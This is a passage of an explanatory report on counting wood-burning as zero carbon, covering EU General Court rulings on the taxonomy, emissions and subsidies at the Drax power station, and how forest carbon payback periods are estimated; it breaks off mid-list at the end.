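Two challenges to the taxonomy's treatment of wood energy reached the General Court. Both concerned the Commission's refusal to review its criteria for sustainable investments and did not directly challenge the ETS rule that counts wood burning as zero carbon.

ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, brought case T-579/22, which also covered plastics and organic chemicals. The court dismissed it on 10 September 2025. Experts appointed by the Commission had advised it to distinguish between kinds of forest biomass, but it had not done so. According to Notre Affaire à Tous' *ClientEarth AISBL c. Commission européenne* (2026), a summary by a French campaign group, the court held that the Commission could choose between scientific views and take account of commercial reality and legal certainty for forest owners. The court did not require a full life-cycle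 assessment of each activity. The law requires "conclusive scientific evidence" for the criteria, but this threshold turned out to be lower than the words might suggest, according to *General Court concludes that burning wooden biomass and manufacturing virgin plastic feedstock* (2025) by Brick Court Chambers, the chambers of ClientEarth's barrister.

Robin Wood and other groups challenged the Commission's 2022 reply in case T-575/22. On 18 March 2026 the court again sided with the Commission, this time after examining the land-sector argument itself. It addresses the groups' main objections in paragraphs 259 to 282 of the judgment.

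The groups argued that recording emissions does not reduce them. The court replied that the Commission had never said it did. The Commission's position was that forest biomass helps to reduce emissions when it meets certain criteria. The European Parliament and the Council of governments had based RED II on that position.

The groups then argued that a forest takes far longer to regrow than a crop, and that the Commission had not explained how the land sector would make up for the emissions in the meantime. The court found the explanation in the LULUCF Regulation's requirement that removals at least match emissions. It did not calculate how long any forest would take to regrow. It said in paragraph 262 that if the groups meant to dispute whether forest biomass is genuinely renewable, they could not do so by complaining about the Commission. RED II classes biomass that meets the conditions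 as renewable, and the court called this "a premiss established by the legislature", which the Commission has no power to set aside.

The court accepted the groups' point that the account compares forests with a reference level, which is a projection based on past harvesting. It did not regard this as a manifest error by the Commission, because adding the CO2 from burning to the taxonomy criteria could have led to double accounting. The groups also objected that the land-sector account cannot show how far energy use is responsible for overcutting. In paragraph 270 the court pointed to the rule that officials drawing up the projection must assume that the split between wood for products and wood for energy stays as it was in 2000–2009, so an increase in harvesting for bioenergy appears as a debit. The court considered this "sufficiently targeted".

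The rule captures some of what the groups were worried about. Products such as beams store carbon for years, while the account treats the carbon in wood used for energy as released at once, so a shift from beams to pellets worsens the result. But the debit goes into a national total, where gains elsewhere can cancel it, and the total does not show which power station bought the wood. The projection still includes the amount of burning that was normal in 2000–2009.

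The court's reasoning on imports is weaker. The groups pointed out that the LULUCF Regulation does not apply to wood from outside the EU. The court answered that this had no bearing on the Commission's reply, because the criteria in Article 29 apply equally to EU and imported wood. It referred to the test of whether the country of origin is a party to the Paris Agreement. The United States had left the agreement about seven weeks before the judgment, although it was still a party in 2022, when the decision under review was made. Applying the same criteria also does not mean that the carbon is accounted for in the same way, because felling in Sweden enters an account with a binding EU commitment and felling in Georgia does not.

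Finally, the groups argued that the Commission's reasoning was circular, because the sustainability criteria rely on the saving test to protect the climate and the saving test relies on the land-sector account. The court rejected this in paragraphs 280 and 281. It noted that the phrase "significant climate change mitigation" does not appear in RED II, and repeated that the legislature had chosen to treat qualifying biomass as beneficial and the Commission had merely followed that choice. This reasoning addresses who may question that assumption and leaves open whether it is true of any particular forest.

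The court's standard of review explains much of its ruling. In complex scientific matters, judges check the Commission's assessment for manifest error rather than substituting their own, and challengers need evidence strong enough to make the Commission's factual findings implausible. The court also held that the relevant articles of the Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention were too general for the challengers to use against the Commission's criteria. It decided that the Commission had lawfully refused to change the taxonomy, but it did not decide that burning wood reduces CO2 in the air, or rule on whether the legislature was entitled to assume so in RED II.

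ClientEarth's appeal, C-746/25 P, was pending in March 2026. At the end of May, Carbon Pulse's *Non-profits appeal EU green taxonomy ruling over forestry, bioenergy criteria* (2026) reported an appeal that is almost certainly against the March judgment, since ClientEarth's case did not concern forestry.

Even a successful appeal might leave the legislature's assumption in place. In September 2026 the General Court dismissed another Aarhus case, T-120/24, on the EU's climate targets. Eckes and Mähönen (2026) explain in *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU's Climate Ambition* that organisations cannot use the Aarhus Regulation to attack indirectly a level of ambition that the legislature has fixed. The same limit applies to the zero for qualifying wood, because the legislature has now fixed that too, in a directive. Opponents would have to persuade the Parliament and the Council to amend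 the directive, or persuade a national court to ask the Court of Justice whether it is valid.

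## Measuring what is left out: the Drax power station

The Drax power station, near Selby in North Yorkshire, opened in the 1970s to burn coal. Its owner, Drax Group, converted four of the six units to wood pellets between 2013 and 2018, and the plant no longer burns coal. It now supplies about 5 per cent of Britain's electricity, according to Ember's *UK's largest emitter Drax reports record emissions in 2025* (2026). Ember is an energy think tank that wants Britain to stop burning wood for power, but most of the figures needed to measure the emissions counted as zero come from Drax itself.

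Drax Group's plants generated 16.07 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours) in 2025, about 15.4 TWh (95.6 per cent) of it from biomass. The station burned 7.74 million tonnes of fuel to produce the biomass power, nearly all wood pellets. The table groups the fuel by country and type, using data from Drax's *ESG Performance Report 2025* (2026).

| Million tonnes, 2025 | Sawmill and other industry residues | Low-grade trunks and thinnings | Other | Total |
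|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.61 | 2.92 | 0.29 | 5.81 |
| Canada | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Latvia | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Total | 3.47 | 3.83 | 0.44 | 7.74 |

Low-grade trunks are those that sawmills reject. Thinnings are trees that foresters remove to give the rest more room to grow. Together they made up 49 per cent of the fuel, slightly more than sawmill residues such as sawdust. The "other" column covers branches, treetops, salvaged trees and non-woody material. Less than 1 per cent of the fuel came from Britain, and none of that was wood.

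### Estimating the CO2

Almost all the carbon in a pellet leaves the chimney as CO2, so anyone who knows the weight of the fuel can estimate the emissions:

CO2 = tonnes of pellets × dry share × carbon share × 44/12

Booth (2026), in *Should EU citizens pay to prop up Drax*, puts the station's consumption in 2024 at about 7.6 million tonnes. If pellets are 93 per cent dry matter, and half of the dry matter is carbon, the result is:

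7.6 million × 0.93 × 0.50 × 44/12 = 13.0 million tonnes of CO2

The two shares are assumptions, but reasonable alternatives change the result only slightly. Assuming 95 per cent dry matter in the pellets would give 13.2 million tonnes. Using Chatham House's figure of 480 kg of carbon per tonne, which comes from Drax's emissions reports, would give 13.4 million. For 2025, the first set of assumptions gives 13.2 million tonnes and Chatham House's figure gives 13.6 million.

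Drax discloses somewhat higher figures of 13.9 million tonnes of biogenic CO2 in 2024 and 14.1 million in 2025. These totals cover the whole group, which could well explain the difference. According to Drax's *Environment, Social and Governance (ESG) Sustainability Basis of Reporting* (2026), they include emissions from wood that the company's North American pellet mills burn to dry their raw material, and from vegetable-oil fuel in its British freight trains. Ember attributes the full 14.1 million tonnes to the power station, which probably overstates the station's own emissions by around 5 per cent. Ember notes that Drax first reported 13.3 million tonnes for 2024 and revised the figure a year later.

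The group also supplied about 2 million tonnes of pellets to other users, many of them in Asia. Burning those would release roughly another 3.5 million tonnes of CO2. The disclosed total is too small to include both these emissions and the station's.

Drax still measures the CO2 that the exemption leaves out. The station weighs and samples its fuel to work out how much CO2 it releases, and reports the result as a memo item under the UK ETS. But this measurement gets less scrutiny than the emissions that count. The accounting firm PwC checked Drax's Scope 1 emissions (the direct emissions that the company includes in its own total), which were 0.3 million tonnes in 2025. PwC did not check the biogenic figure, which is 47 times as large. Other wood-burning plants publish less. Ember had to estimate the CO2 from two of them, Lynemouth and Teesside, from the electricity they generated.

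The practice of counting wood burning as zero carbon has also spread from emissions trading to corporate targets. Drax aims to reach net zero by 2040, a target that leaves out the CO2 from burning wood. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate goals, validated the target in early 2026. Drax's Scope 1 emissions fell by 82 per cent between 2020 and 2025, during which time it stopped burning coal. Over the same years its biogenic CO2 rose from 13.6 to 14.1 million tonnes. The combined total fell by 6 per cent.

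### Wood, coal and gas per unit of electricity

The next table compares emissions per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. The coal and gas rows use the Finnish emission factors from Chatham House, with an assumed efficiency for each plant.

| Emissions | kg per MWh |
|---|---|
| Drax's reported generation emissions | 13 |
| Drax's pellet supply chain | 87 |
| Burning the pellets at Drax (estimate for 2025) | 860–890 |
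| Hard coal plant, 40 per cent efficient | 855 |
| Gas plant, 50 per cent efficient | about 400 |

At the chimney, Drax emits about as much CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity as a coal plant and roughly twice as much as a gas plant. Ember's figures are higher, at 940 kg for wood and 480 kg for gas, but their ratio is similar. Its figure for wood seems to include emissions from the pellet mills, and its figure for gas implies a plant that is only about 42 per cent efficient.

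The estimate for Drax is lower than the 1,008 kg of CO2 per MWh that Britain's default factor for wood gives at 40 per cent efficiency. Drax's dry pellets evidently release less CO2 per unit of energy than the default factor.

Subsidy rules limit only the station's supply-chain emissions, shown in the second row of the table. These must stay below 180 kg per MWh, and Drax's are 87 kg. The limit excludes emissions from burning the pellets, which are about ten times as high.

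Ember ranks Drax as Britain's largest single source of CO2, with more than four times the emissions of the Pembroke gas power station in second place. When Ember made the same charge some years ago, the company called its calculations "flawed", according to BusinessGreen's *Drax branded UK's 'biggest carbon polluter' in latest biomass subsidy row*. Ember takes the emissions figure from Drax's annual report, so the figure is hardly in dispute. The two sides disagree about whether to rank a wood-burning plant by its chimney emissions without counting the CO2 that forests absorb. The ranking is a sound measure of what the zero-carbon rule leaves out, but it doesn't give the station's net effect on the climate.

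### What the zero and the subsidies are worth

A permit in the EU ETS cost about €86 in October 2026, according to Booth. At that price, permits for the 13.2 to 13.6 million tonnes that the station released in 2025 would have cost between €1.1 billion and €1.2 billion, or about €75 per MWh. Permits for a gas plant of 50 per cent efficiency would have cost about €35 per MWh. These figures only indicate the scale, because Drax belongs to the UK ETS, where permits are priced separately. If Drax had to buy permits, it would burn less wood, so the government could not expect to collect the whole sum.

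Besides having its wood-burning emissions counted as zero, the station receives subsidies that consumers pay for through their electricity bills. Three of its units are in the Renewables Obligation, under which the energy regulator Ofgem issues certificates for renewable electricity and suppliers have to buy them. The fourth has a contract for difference, which tops up the market price of electricity to an agreed "strike price". Ember's *£1bn but falling* (2026) puts the total subsidy at a record £999 million in 2025, with £728 million from the certificates and £271 million from the contract. That is about £65 per MWh, or £13 per household. The subsidy was larger than the station's adjusted operating earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, which were £725 million.

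Totals for earlier years depend on the period and method. The National Audit Office's *The government's support for biomass* (2024) counted a net £6.5 billion for Drax, out of £22 billion in government support for heat and power from biomass between 2002 and 2023. Ember's total for Drax from 2012 to the end of 2025 is £8.72 billion.

### The contract for 2027 to 2031

In November 2025 Drax and the government signed a new contract covering all four units from April 2027 to March 2031. Drax's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2026) gives the main terms. The contract supports about 6 TWh a year at a strike price of £109.90 per MWh in 2012 prices, which Ember converts to £153 in 2024 prices. Drax may sell more electricity than that, but without the subsidy.

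Ember expects the annual subsidy to fall to about £460 million. Most of the saving comes from subsidising much less electricity, since £460 million for 6 TWh is about £77 per MWh, a higher rate than in 2025. Emissions should fall to around 5.8 million tonnes of CO2 a year unless Drax generates a lot of unsubsidised power. The UK ETS will still count the CO2 from that extra power as zero, so whether Drax generates it will depend partly on the exemption.

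The contract also tightens the conditions on the wood:

- All of it must come from sustainable sources, where the current rules require 70 per cent.
- The limit on supply-chain emissions drops from 180 to 131.76 kg per MWh.
- Wood from primary and old-growth forests, which have seen little or no logging, no longer qualifies for support.

The limit of 131.76 kg represents the same 80 per cent saving that the EU requires of new plants. Drax's average of 87 kg already meets it, although individual consignments may not. Like the EU test, the limit leaves out the CO2 from burning the pellets.

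The other two changes could affect which forests supply the station. Drax has decided that its Canadian mills will stop supplying the station from April 2027, partly because it will need fewer pellets.

### A permit for carbon capture, but no money

Ministers have long justified supporting Drax partly on the grounds that it could adopt bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which means burning biomass and storing the CO2 underground. In August 2026 the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, gave Drax a permit to add capture equipment to two of its four units. Salvador (2026), in *Drax receives carbon-capture permit as funding question remains*, reports that the equipment is designed to capture 95 per cent of the CO2. Drax must report the average capture rate over a full year of operation. If that average is below 95 per cent, Drax must either propose improvements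 or persuade the regulator that 95 per cent is not reasonably achievable.

According to the agency's decision, operating the plant depends on government funding, which Drax does not have. The decision does not cover the pipeline or the storage site under the North Sea. Ember estimates that conversion would need about £30 billion in new subsidies. Drax spent very little on BECCS in 2025 and expects to commit "limited resources for the foreseeable future" to carbon removal. It blames the regulatory environment in Britain and the United States.

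Because its wood emissions are counted as zero, Drax has no reason to pay for carbon capture equipment itself. A coal plant that captured its CO2 would need fewer permits, but Drax already needs none for its wood, so capture wouldn't save it any permit costs. Drax would have to be paid separately for the CO2 it stored.

### Who checks the wood

The main evidence that Drax's wood meets the rules is certification by the Sustainable Biomass Program (SBP), a scheme for the biomass industry. Independent certification bodies audit pellet suppliers against SBP's standards, and regulators in Britain and the EU accept the certificates as evidence of compliance. In 2025, 99.95 per cent of the wood the station burned carried an "SBP compliant" claim. SBP's newer standards add a principle on forest carbon, and all of Drax's pellet plants had passed an audit against them by the November 2025 deadline.

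Drax also collects data from its pellet suppliers through a questionnaire. It reports to the authorities each month on the amount, type and origin of the biomass and on its supply-chain emissions, and an outside auditor reviews those reports once a year. The auditor gives "limited assurance", meaning it carried out some checks and found nothing to suggest that the data are materially wrong. In its statement on Drax's 2025 figures, PwC describes this as substantially lower assurance than a fuller audit would give. Bureau Veritas, which checked the share of certified wood, worked from a sample and did not test the accuracy of meters at the sites.

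The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, examined this system in January 2024. It found that the government relied on information from generators, certification schemes and limited-assurance audits, and could not show that its approach to ensuring generators comply was adequate. It did not conclude that Drax's pellets broke the rules. Drax welcomed the report and stressed the part that gave sustainable biomass a role in reaching net zero, according to Canadian Biomass' *Drax, U.K. REA welcome NAO report on government support for biomass* (2024).

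The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee then held its own inquiry. In 2025, Salvador writes, it questioned whether the contract for 2027 to 2031 was good value for consumers. Drax cites an analysis by the consultancy Baringa, published on Drax's website, which estimates that the contract could save consumers up to £3.1 billion compared with other sources of electricity. The estimate covers only the cost of electricity and does not address whether the wood is sustainable.

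### Wood from Canada's old forests

The most damaging allegations came from a 2022 investigation of Drax's Canadian wood supply by the BBC's *Panorama*. Ember says the BBC's reporting showed examples of loggers cutting rare old-growth forest, which mills then turned into pellets.

Drax says that 85 per cent of the fibre it used in Canada in 2025 was sawdust and other sawmill waste, and that the rest was forest residue, a term it uses to include low-grade trunks. It argues that using this material is better than having it burned in the forest or at the roadside. That is a fair point about branches that would otherwise be burned. But the 85 per cent figure does not show where the wood came from, because a sawmill that cuts up logs from an old forest also produces sawdust, which Drax can accurately call a residue.

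In May 2023, Ofgem began investigating the data governance and controls for Drax's "profiling data", an annual return that describes the kinds of forest and wood behind each consignment. Drax could not show Ofgem how it had arrived at its return for the year to March 2022, according to New Power's *Drax Power to pay £25M to redress fund*. It also could not support what it had reported about forest type and sawlogs (logs good enough for a sawmill) in its Canadian consignments. Ofgem concluded in August 2024 that inadequate controls had contributed to misreporting, and Drax agreed to pay £25 million into the regulator's redress fund.

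Ofgem found no evidence that the biomass was unsustainable or that Ofgem itself had issued certificates wrongly, The Independent's *Drax to pay £25m penalty for data-reporting breach after wood-burning probe* reported. Drax's chief executive, Will Gardiner, welcomed both findings and noted that Ofgem had seen no sign of deliberate misreporting. He also said the company was investing in better evidence, City AM's *Drax* reported.

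Drax could make the payment and still be cleared because Ofgem does not use profiling data when it issues certificates, as Northern Financial Review's *Drax to pay Ofgem £25m after investigation* (2024) explains. Drax could misreport the type of forest without losing any subsidy. The rules also required only 70 per cent of the wood to come from sustainable sources, so some pellets from an old forest would not by themselves have put the company in breach. The BBC's findings are therefore consistent with Ofgem's and don't show that Drax claimed subsidies it was not entitled to.

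As part of the settlement, Drax agreed to correct its return and to commission an external audit of its data for the year to March 2024. It appointed Forvis Mazars, whose audit covers 98 per cent of Drax's international supply chain. The auditors have finished the first phase, according to Ofgem's *Progress update on independent audit of Drax*.

In August 2025 a second regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees financial markets, began to investigate whether Drax's annual reports for 2021 to 2023 had misled investors about the sustainability of its Canadian biomass. It interviewed people from the company and reviewed thousands of pages. In June 2026 it closed the case because it had found no evidence that justified further action. In Drax's *Closure of Investigation by the FCA*, Gardiner said that Drax had worked constructively with the regulator and was pleased with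 the outcome. The result helps Drax on the charge of misleading investors, but the FCA did not try to decide whether the wood was sustainable, which was outside its remit.

### Compliance and the climate

None of these inquiries measured whether the station adds CO2 to the air once forests are taken into account. Auditors and regulators mostly examined documents, and the accuracy of a document does not show whether burning the wood it describes is harmful. Better audits would correct the documents, but the station could still burn properly certified trunks from a stand of trees that would otherwise have kept growing.

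The dispute about Canada also concerns a small part of the fuel. Canadian trunks made up 1 per cent of what the station burned in 2025, and all Canadian wood, including sawmill residues and branches, made up 12 per cent. The small share doesn't excuse felling an old forest, which can seriously harm wildlife and release carbon that takes a very long time to return. But the station's effect on the climate depends far more on the 2.9 million tonnes of low-grade trunks and thinnings from the United States, nearly all of which is presumably certified. The European Academies' Science Advisory Council, which Ember quotes, doubts the benefit of such wood too, saying that using woody biomass for power "is not effective in mitigating climate change".

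Besides certificates, Drax bases its case on the carbon stored in forests. In its *Basis of Reporting*, it accepts that biomass should not automatically be assumed to be carbon neutral, and that its effect depends on how and where companies obtain it. Drax defends counting chimney emissions as zero as a way to avoid double counting, and says the real test is the forests' carbon stock. It buys only from regions where that stock is stable or rising, or where natural disturbances such as fire, rather than its own sourcing, explain the decline. Drax concludes from this that the forests absorb at least as much carbon in connection with its biomass as burning it releases.

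The evidence does not establish that conclusion, because a stable carbon stock might have risen if the mills had bought less wood. The exception for natural disturbances weakens the claim further. If fires are shrinking a region's carbon stock, its forests are losing more carbon than they absorb, regardless of who is to blame. Drax would then have to show separately that the growth it relies on would not have happened anyway.

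Drax has begun work that could address this. It has developed a method for estimating how demand for biomass affects forest carbon, including under future scenarios, and a satellite-based tool for tracking stocks in the areas that supply it. It has promised evidence on its main sourcing areas by the end of 2026. A comparison with the same forests under lower demand for pellets would be much more informative than maps of rising or stable stocks, which would mostly confirm what Drax already says.

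## Calculating a payback period

Researchers estimate how burning wood affects atmospheric CO2 by comparing two futures for the same land, one with the burning and one without. Just after the burning, the air usually holds more CO2 than if the electricity had come from another source. This extra CO2 is the carbon debt, and the payback period is the time until regrowth cancels it.

### Debt, relative gain and payback

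The debt at the start is a subtraction:

carbon debt = CO2 from the wood − CO2 from the energy source it displaces

Harvested land then gains or loses some carbon each year, and so would the same land if nobody had harvested it. The difference between the two is the relative gain. Payback comes in year T, when the relative gains add up to the debt:

relative gain in year 1 + year 2 + … + year T = carbon debt

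If the relative gain is the same every year, T is simply the debt divided by the yearly gain.

Counting all the regrowth would make the payback period look much too short. Walker, Cardellichio and colleagues (2010), in *Biomass Sustainability and Carbon Policy Study*, give a hypothetical example in which a stand cut for fuel gains 0.25 tonnes of carbon a year, while the same stand, cut only for timber, gains 0.15. After 50 years the stand cut for fuel has gained 12.5 tonnes, but it would have gained 7.5 of those even if cut only for timber, so only the other 5 tonnes count towards repaying the carbon debt.

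The next table is also an illustration. It assumes that wood emits 1,008 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour, the British default factor at 40 per cent efficiency, and that the land's relative gain is a steady 10 kg a year.

| Source displaced | Its CO2, kg per MWh | Carbon debt, kg | Share of the wood's CO2 that must return | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | 855 | 153 | 15% | about 15 years |
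| Gas | 400 | 608 | 60% | about 61 years |
| Wind | about 0 | 1,008 | 100% | about 101 years |

Every row assumes the same wood, forest and power station. When wood is compared with wind power, payback comes only once the harvested land stores as much carbon as the unharvested land. That never happens if the unharvested trees keep growing as fast as the ones regrowing after harvest.

The coal result is sensitive to small changes in the emissions estimates because the debt is a small difference between two large numbers. If burning pellets emitted 860–890 kg, as estimated for Drax, the debt against coal would be 5 to 35 kg, and regrowth would repay it within four years. The debt against gas would still take 46 to 49 years to repay. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024, so wood no longer displaces coal there and the coal row is out of date for Britain.

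In real forests, the yearly gain varies over time rather than staying at 10 kg. Seedlings take up little carbon at first, while dead roots and litter release it as they rot, so the relative gain can be negative for a decade or more. The gain then speeds up, and slows again as the trees mature. Researchers therefore use forest growth models to estimate it.

### Massachusetts, 2010

The Massachusetts energy department commissioned Walker and colleagues' study from the Manomet Center for Conservation Sciences to inform the state's policy on wood energy. The team used a US Forest Service model to simulate 90 years of growth on 88 survey plots of well-stocked natural forest. Loggers took only timber in one set of simulations, and in the other they also took low-quality trees for fuel, along with 65 per cent of the treetops and branches. The team combined two intensities of timber cutting with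 three of fuel cutting in six scenarios.

It based its energy figures on wood-fired power stations in the region, which were only 20 to 25 per cent efficient. They emitted about 1.49 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, including harvesting and transport, compared with 1.02 tonnes for a coal plant and 0.50 for an efficient gas plant. The debt was smaller when wood replaced oil for heating, because wood boilers are nearly as efficient as oil boilers.

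| What the wood replaces | Share of the wood's carbon that must return | Payback in the main scenario | Range over six scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil for heat | 8% | 7 years | 3–15 years |
| Coal for electricity | 31% | 21 years | 12–32 years |
| Gas for heat | 37% | 24 years | 17–37 years |
| Gas for electricity | 66% | over 90 years | 45 to over 90 years |

In the main scenario, the fuel harvest reduced the carbon stored on each acre by an extra 9.6 tonnes. Relative to stands cut only for timber, the land had regained 11 per cent of this after 10 years, 30 per cent after 20 and 47 per cent after 30. Recovery then slowed sharply, reaching 53 per cent after 50 years and 65 per cent after 90. The debt against gas power is about twice the debt against coal, but it takes more than four times as long to repay because of this slowdown. The simulation ended with the stands just short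 of the 66 per cent needed to repay the gas debt, so "over 90 years" could mean 95 years or far longer.

The result for gas also depends heavily on the wood plants being inefficient. A wood plant emitting 1 tonne per megawatt-hour, close to Drax's figure with its supply chain included, would match gas once the forest had reabsorbed half the carbon, which the same stands did after about 35 years. Results also varied widely between plots, and Walker and colleagues advised care in basing policy on the study's averages.

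### Eastern US forests, 2018

In *Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?* (2018), Sterman, Siegel and Rooney-Varga simulated a single year in which wood pellets replaced coal for 278 TWh of electricity, about 18 times what Drax generated from biomass in 2025. They extended a climate model to track carbon in trees, soil and air, and fitted its forest growth rates to Forest Service data for eight types of forest. The forests started in carbon balance, so unharvested land neither gained nor lost carbon, and all regrowth counted as a gain relative to that land.

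The paper gives a payback period of 44 to 104 years for forests that loggers clear-cut and then leave to regrow undisturbed. Summaries of the paper usually cite only this range, which leaves out managed pine plantations, where payback took about 11 to 12 years.

The paper's main example is oak and hickory forest in the south-central United States. Payback took 52 years when loggers thinned the forest, removing a quarter of the trees' carbon, and 82 years when they clear-cut it, removing 95 per cent. Payback never came if the land did not regrow. Nor did it come if the owner replanted with fast-growing pine, because a pine plantation holds at most about 130 tonnes of carbon per hectare and the oak forest about 211. The short payback for plantations therefore applies only where a plantation already stood.

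Sterman and colleagues assumed that the wood plant was 25 per cent efficient, that the coal plant was 35 per cent efficient, and that making the pellets used up 27 per cent of the wood's energy. These assumptions give a debt of about 940 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour, six times the 153 kg in the illustration above. That is too high for a converted coal station like Drax, which is about as efficient with pellets as a typical coal plant. When they tested the case where wood and coal had equal emissions, there was no debt, and the benefit began as soon as the trees regrew. Drax falls somewhere between that test and the main results.

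Other assumptions favoured wood, namely that it always displaced coal and that no fire, disease or later logging interrupted the regrowth. Prisley, Gaudreault and colleagues (2018) objected in *Comment on 'Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?'* that many of the assumptions were unrealistic, including unusually long intervals between harvests. This is a fair criticism of using the clear-cut oak forest to represent the pellet trade, since much of that trade relies on pine that owners cut young.

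### Drax's own mills, 2026

The most relevant recent estimate for Britain comes from Buchholz and Pritchard (2026), in *Bioenergy with Carbon Capture and Storage (BECCS)*. They studied pellets from three Drax mills in Louisiana and Mississippi that supply about 16 per cent of what Drax power station burns. About 71 per cent of the mills' raw material is low-grade trunks from privately owned pine plantations, and the rest is sawmill residue.

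They assumed that without the mills, owners would clear-cut their pines at 25 years and replant. With the mills, owners would also thin the trees at 15 years, because they could sell the thinnings. Thinning helps the remaining trees grow faster, but the stand as a whole takes up less carbon for several decades. The wood displaced average British grid electricity, which emitted 146 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour, far less than a gas plant emits.

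An earlier study led by Buchholz found no benefit from these pellets before 2059. The new study modelled carbon capture on all four of Drax's units from 2030, with 90 per cent of the CO2 permanently stored, and this brought payback forward only to about 2053. If the equipment captured less than 79 per cent, payback would not come before 2058. Drax still has no funding for the equipment, so the estimate without capture is more realistic.

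The study held the British grid's emissions at the 2025 level, though the grid is likely to get cleaner. A cleaner grid would increase the carbon debt from each new load of wood and delay payback. When the study assumed a grid more than twice as carbon-intensive, payback came earlier, in 2046. The result depends most on the assumption that owners would not have thinned their pines without the pellet mills. Buchholz and Pritchard based that assumption on the advice of regional experts.

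Cheng, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Carbon Emission Impacts of Forest-Based Bioenergy in the Southern U.S.*, are more optimistic about pine. They modelled hypothetical plants running from 2030 to 2060 in eight southern wood-supply areas. With carbon capture, payback took less than 10 years in pine-dominated areas on the coastal plain and the Gulf coast. In a mostly hardwood area of Virginia, payback never occurred. Their study covers more of the South than Buchholz and Pritchard's but is less close to Drax's actual supply chain.

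### Cutting again, and cutting more every year

A payback period for one harvest assumes that nobody cuts the stand again before regrowth has repaid the debt. In the illustration, suppose that wood displaces gas and the owner cuts the stand again after 40 years for another megawatt-hour. By then regrowth has repaid 400 of the 608 kg. The second harvest adds 608 kg to the remaining 208, and at 10 kg a year regrowth does not repay the total of 816 kg until year 122. If the owner keeps cutting every 40 years, each cycle adds 608 kg and repays only 400, so the debt keeps growing.

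When wood replaces coal, the same 40-year cycle is long enough, because regrowth absorbs the 153 kg in 15 years and another 247 kg before the next harvest. Walker and colleagues note that owners who manage their forests for timber tend to cut fairly often, so actual payback periods in Massachusetts may be longer than the study's estimates.

A power station also takes on new debt each year, even if it never uses the same stand twice. If it replaces one megawatt-hour of coal power a year, it adds 153 kg of debt annually, while each stand cut earlier repays 10 kg a year. Repayments overtake new debt after about 15 years, but the total debt returns to zero only after about 31, twice the payback period for a single harvest. In Massachusetts, a single harvest repaid its debt against coal in 21 years, but Walker and colleagues found that after 40 years of continuous burning, net emissions from wood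 were still 3 per cent higher than from coal and 110 per cent higher than from gas.

If the industry grows, its total debt takes even longer to clear. In the coal illustration, a plant whose output rises from zero by the same amount every year clears its debt after about 46 years. A plant whose output grows by a constant percentage never clears its debt if growth exceeds about 6.5 per cent a year, which is 1 divided by the 15.3-year payback period. Each harvest is repaid in about 15 years, but by then the plant is burning so much more wood that the new debts outweigh the gains from earlier harvests.

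Sterman and colleagues modelled an American pellet industry that clear-cuts oak and hickory forest and grows tenfold between 2016 and 2050. If growth stopped in 2050, CO2 in the air, compared with continued coal use, would keep rising for another 56 years and would not fall below its starting level until about 2194. They correctly say that CO2 rises for as long as regrowth falls short of the new debt plus the carbon that the land is losing. Their broader claim, that growth raises CO2 whatever the parameters as long as each harvest starts with a debt, is too strong, because a steadily growing plant in the coal illustration does clear its debt.

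According to *Impacts of unprecedented wood demand for bioenergy in the Southeastern US*, planned plants would raise the region's demand for biomass by 53 per cent. The preprint used two models that allowed for market responses, such as buyers getting wood from farther away. These responses spread the effects more thinly but did not remove them. In the models, forest carbon stayed lower, and pine plantations replaced 11 per cent of the region's natural upland forest.

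### Why repaying the carbon does not undo the warming

At payback, the air holds as much CO2 as it would have if nobody had burned the wood. But the extra CO2 has trapped heat in every year until then. Walker and colleagues therefore distinguish payback from a later point, when the lower CO2 after payback has made up for the earlier damage. That point comes later if a policymaker gives more weight to the near term.

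Tonne-years give a rough measure of the difference. One tonne of CO2 that stays in the air for ten years counts as ten tonne-years. Against gas, the debt in the illustration falls from 608 kg to zero over 61 years, which adds up to about 18.5 tonne-years. After payback, the air holds less CO2 than it would have with gas, but that saving has to build up to 18.5 tonne-years to offset the earlier debt. If the land stops gaining carbon once all the wood's carbon has returned, this takes until about year 127. It takes until year 31 against coal, and it never happens against wind because even full regrowth leaves no saving. These dates are approximate because the measure ignores the CO2 that oceans absorb and the delay before the planet warms.

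Buchholz and Pritchard report a cumulative difference of 1,148 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent up to payback. This figure must be in tonne-years, since they put all the carbon in the sourcing forest at 152 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. They also put the extra CO2 over 2038–2042 at 30 per cent of Britain's carbon budget for those years. That comparison is misleading if they also added up the extra CO2 in tonne-years, because a carbon budget counts each tonne only once, when it is emitted.

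Other researchers have tried to express the warming as an emission factor. *Assessing decarbonization strategies and industrial symbiosis in the chemical and waste-to-energy sector* uses a method by Cherubini and colleagues that gives biogenic CO2 a warming value between 0 and 1, with fossil CO2 at 1. The value rises with the time between planting and harvest. On that scale, the zero used in emissions trading law is appropriate for plants that regrow almost at once, but too low for trees that take decades.

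A payback period arguably matters less if it ends well before global temperature peaks. The peak depends mainly on the total CO2 that people have added to the air by then, so a debt that regrowth has already cleared adds little to it, whereas much of the CO2 from coal or gas would still be there. But a debt still outstanding at the peak makes it higher, and Sterman and colleagues warn that some damage may be irreversible by the time the trees have regrown. Buchholz and Pritchard estimate that burning these pellets, with or without carbon capture, will still have left extra CO2 in the air in 2050, the year by which Britain is legally bound to reach net zero.

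## Why payback estimates range from years to centuries

Published payback periods for burning forest wood range from less than one year to 1,000 years, according to *Areas of concern and disagreement in the climate effects of bioenergy* (2026), a review of the research. Forests differ, but much of the spread comes from researchers' choices. They have to decide what would otherwise have happened to the wood and the land, how much forest to include, how landowners respond to new demand, which energy the wood replaces, and how many years to count.

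### A British model with 29 scenarios

A model built for Britain's energy department shows how much these choices matter. Stephenson and MacKay (2014), in *Life Cycle Impacts of Biomass Electricity in 2020*, used it to compare 29 ways in which North American forests might supply British power stations. For each scenario they worked out:

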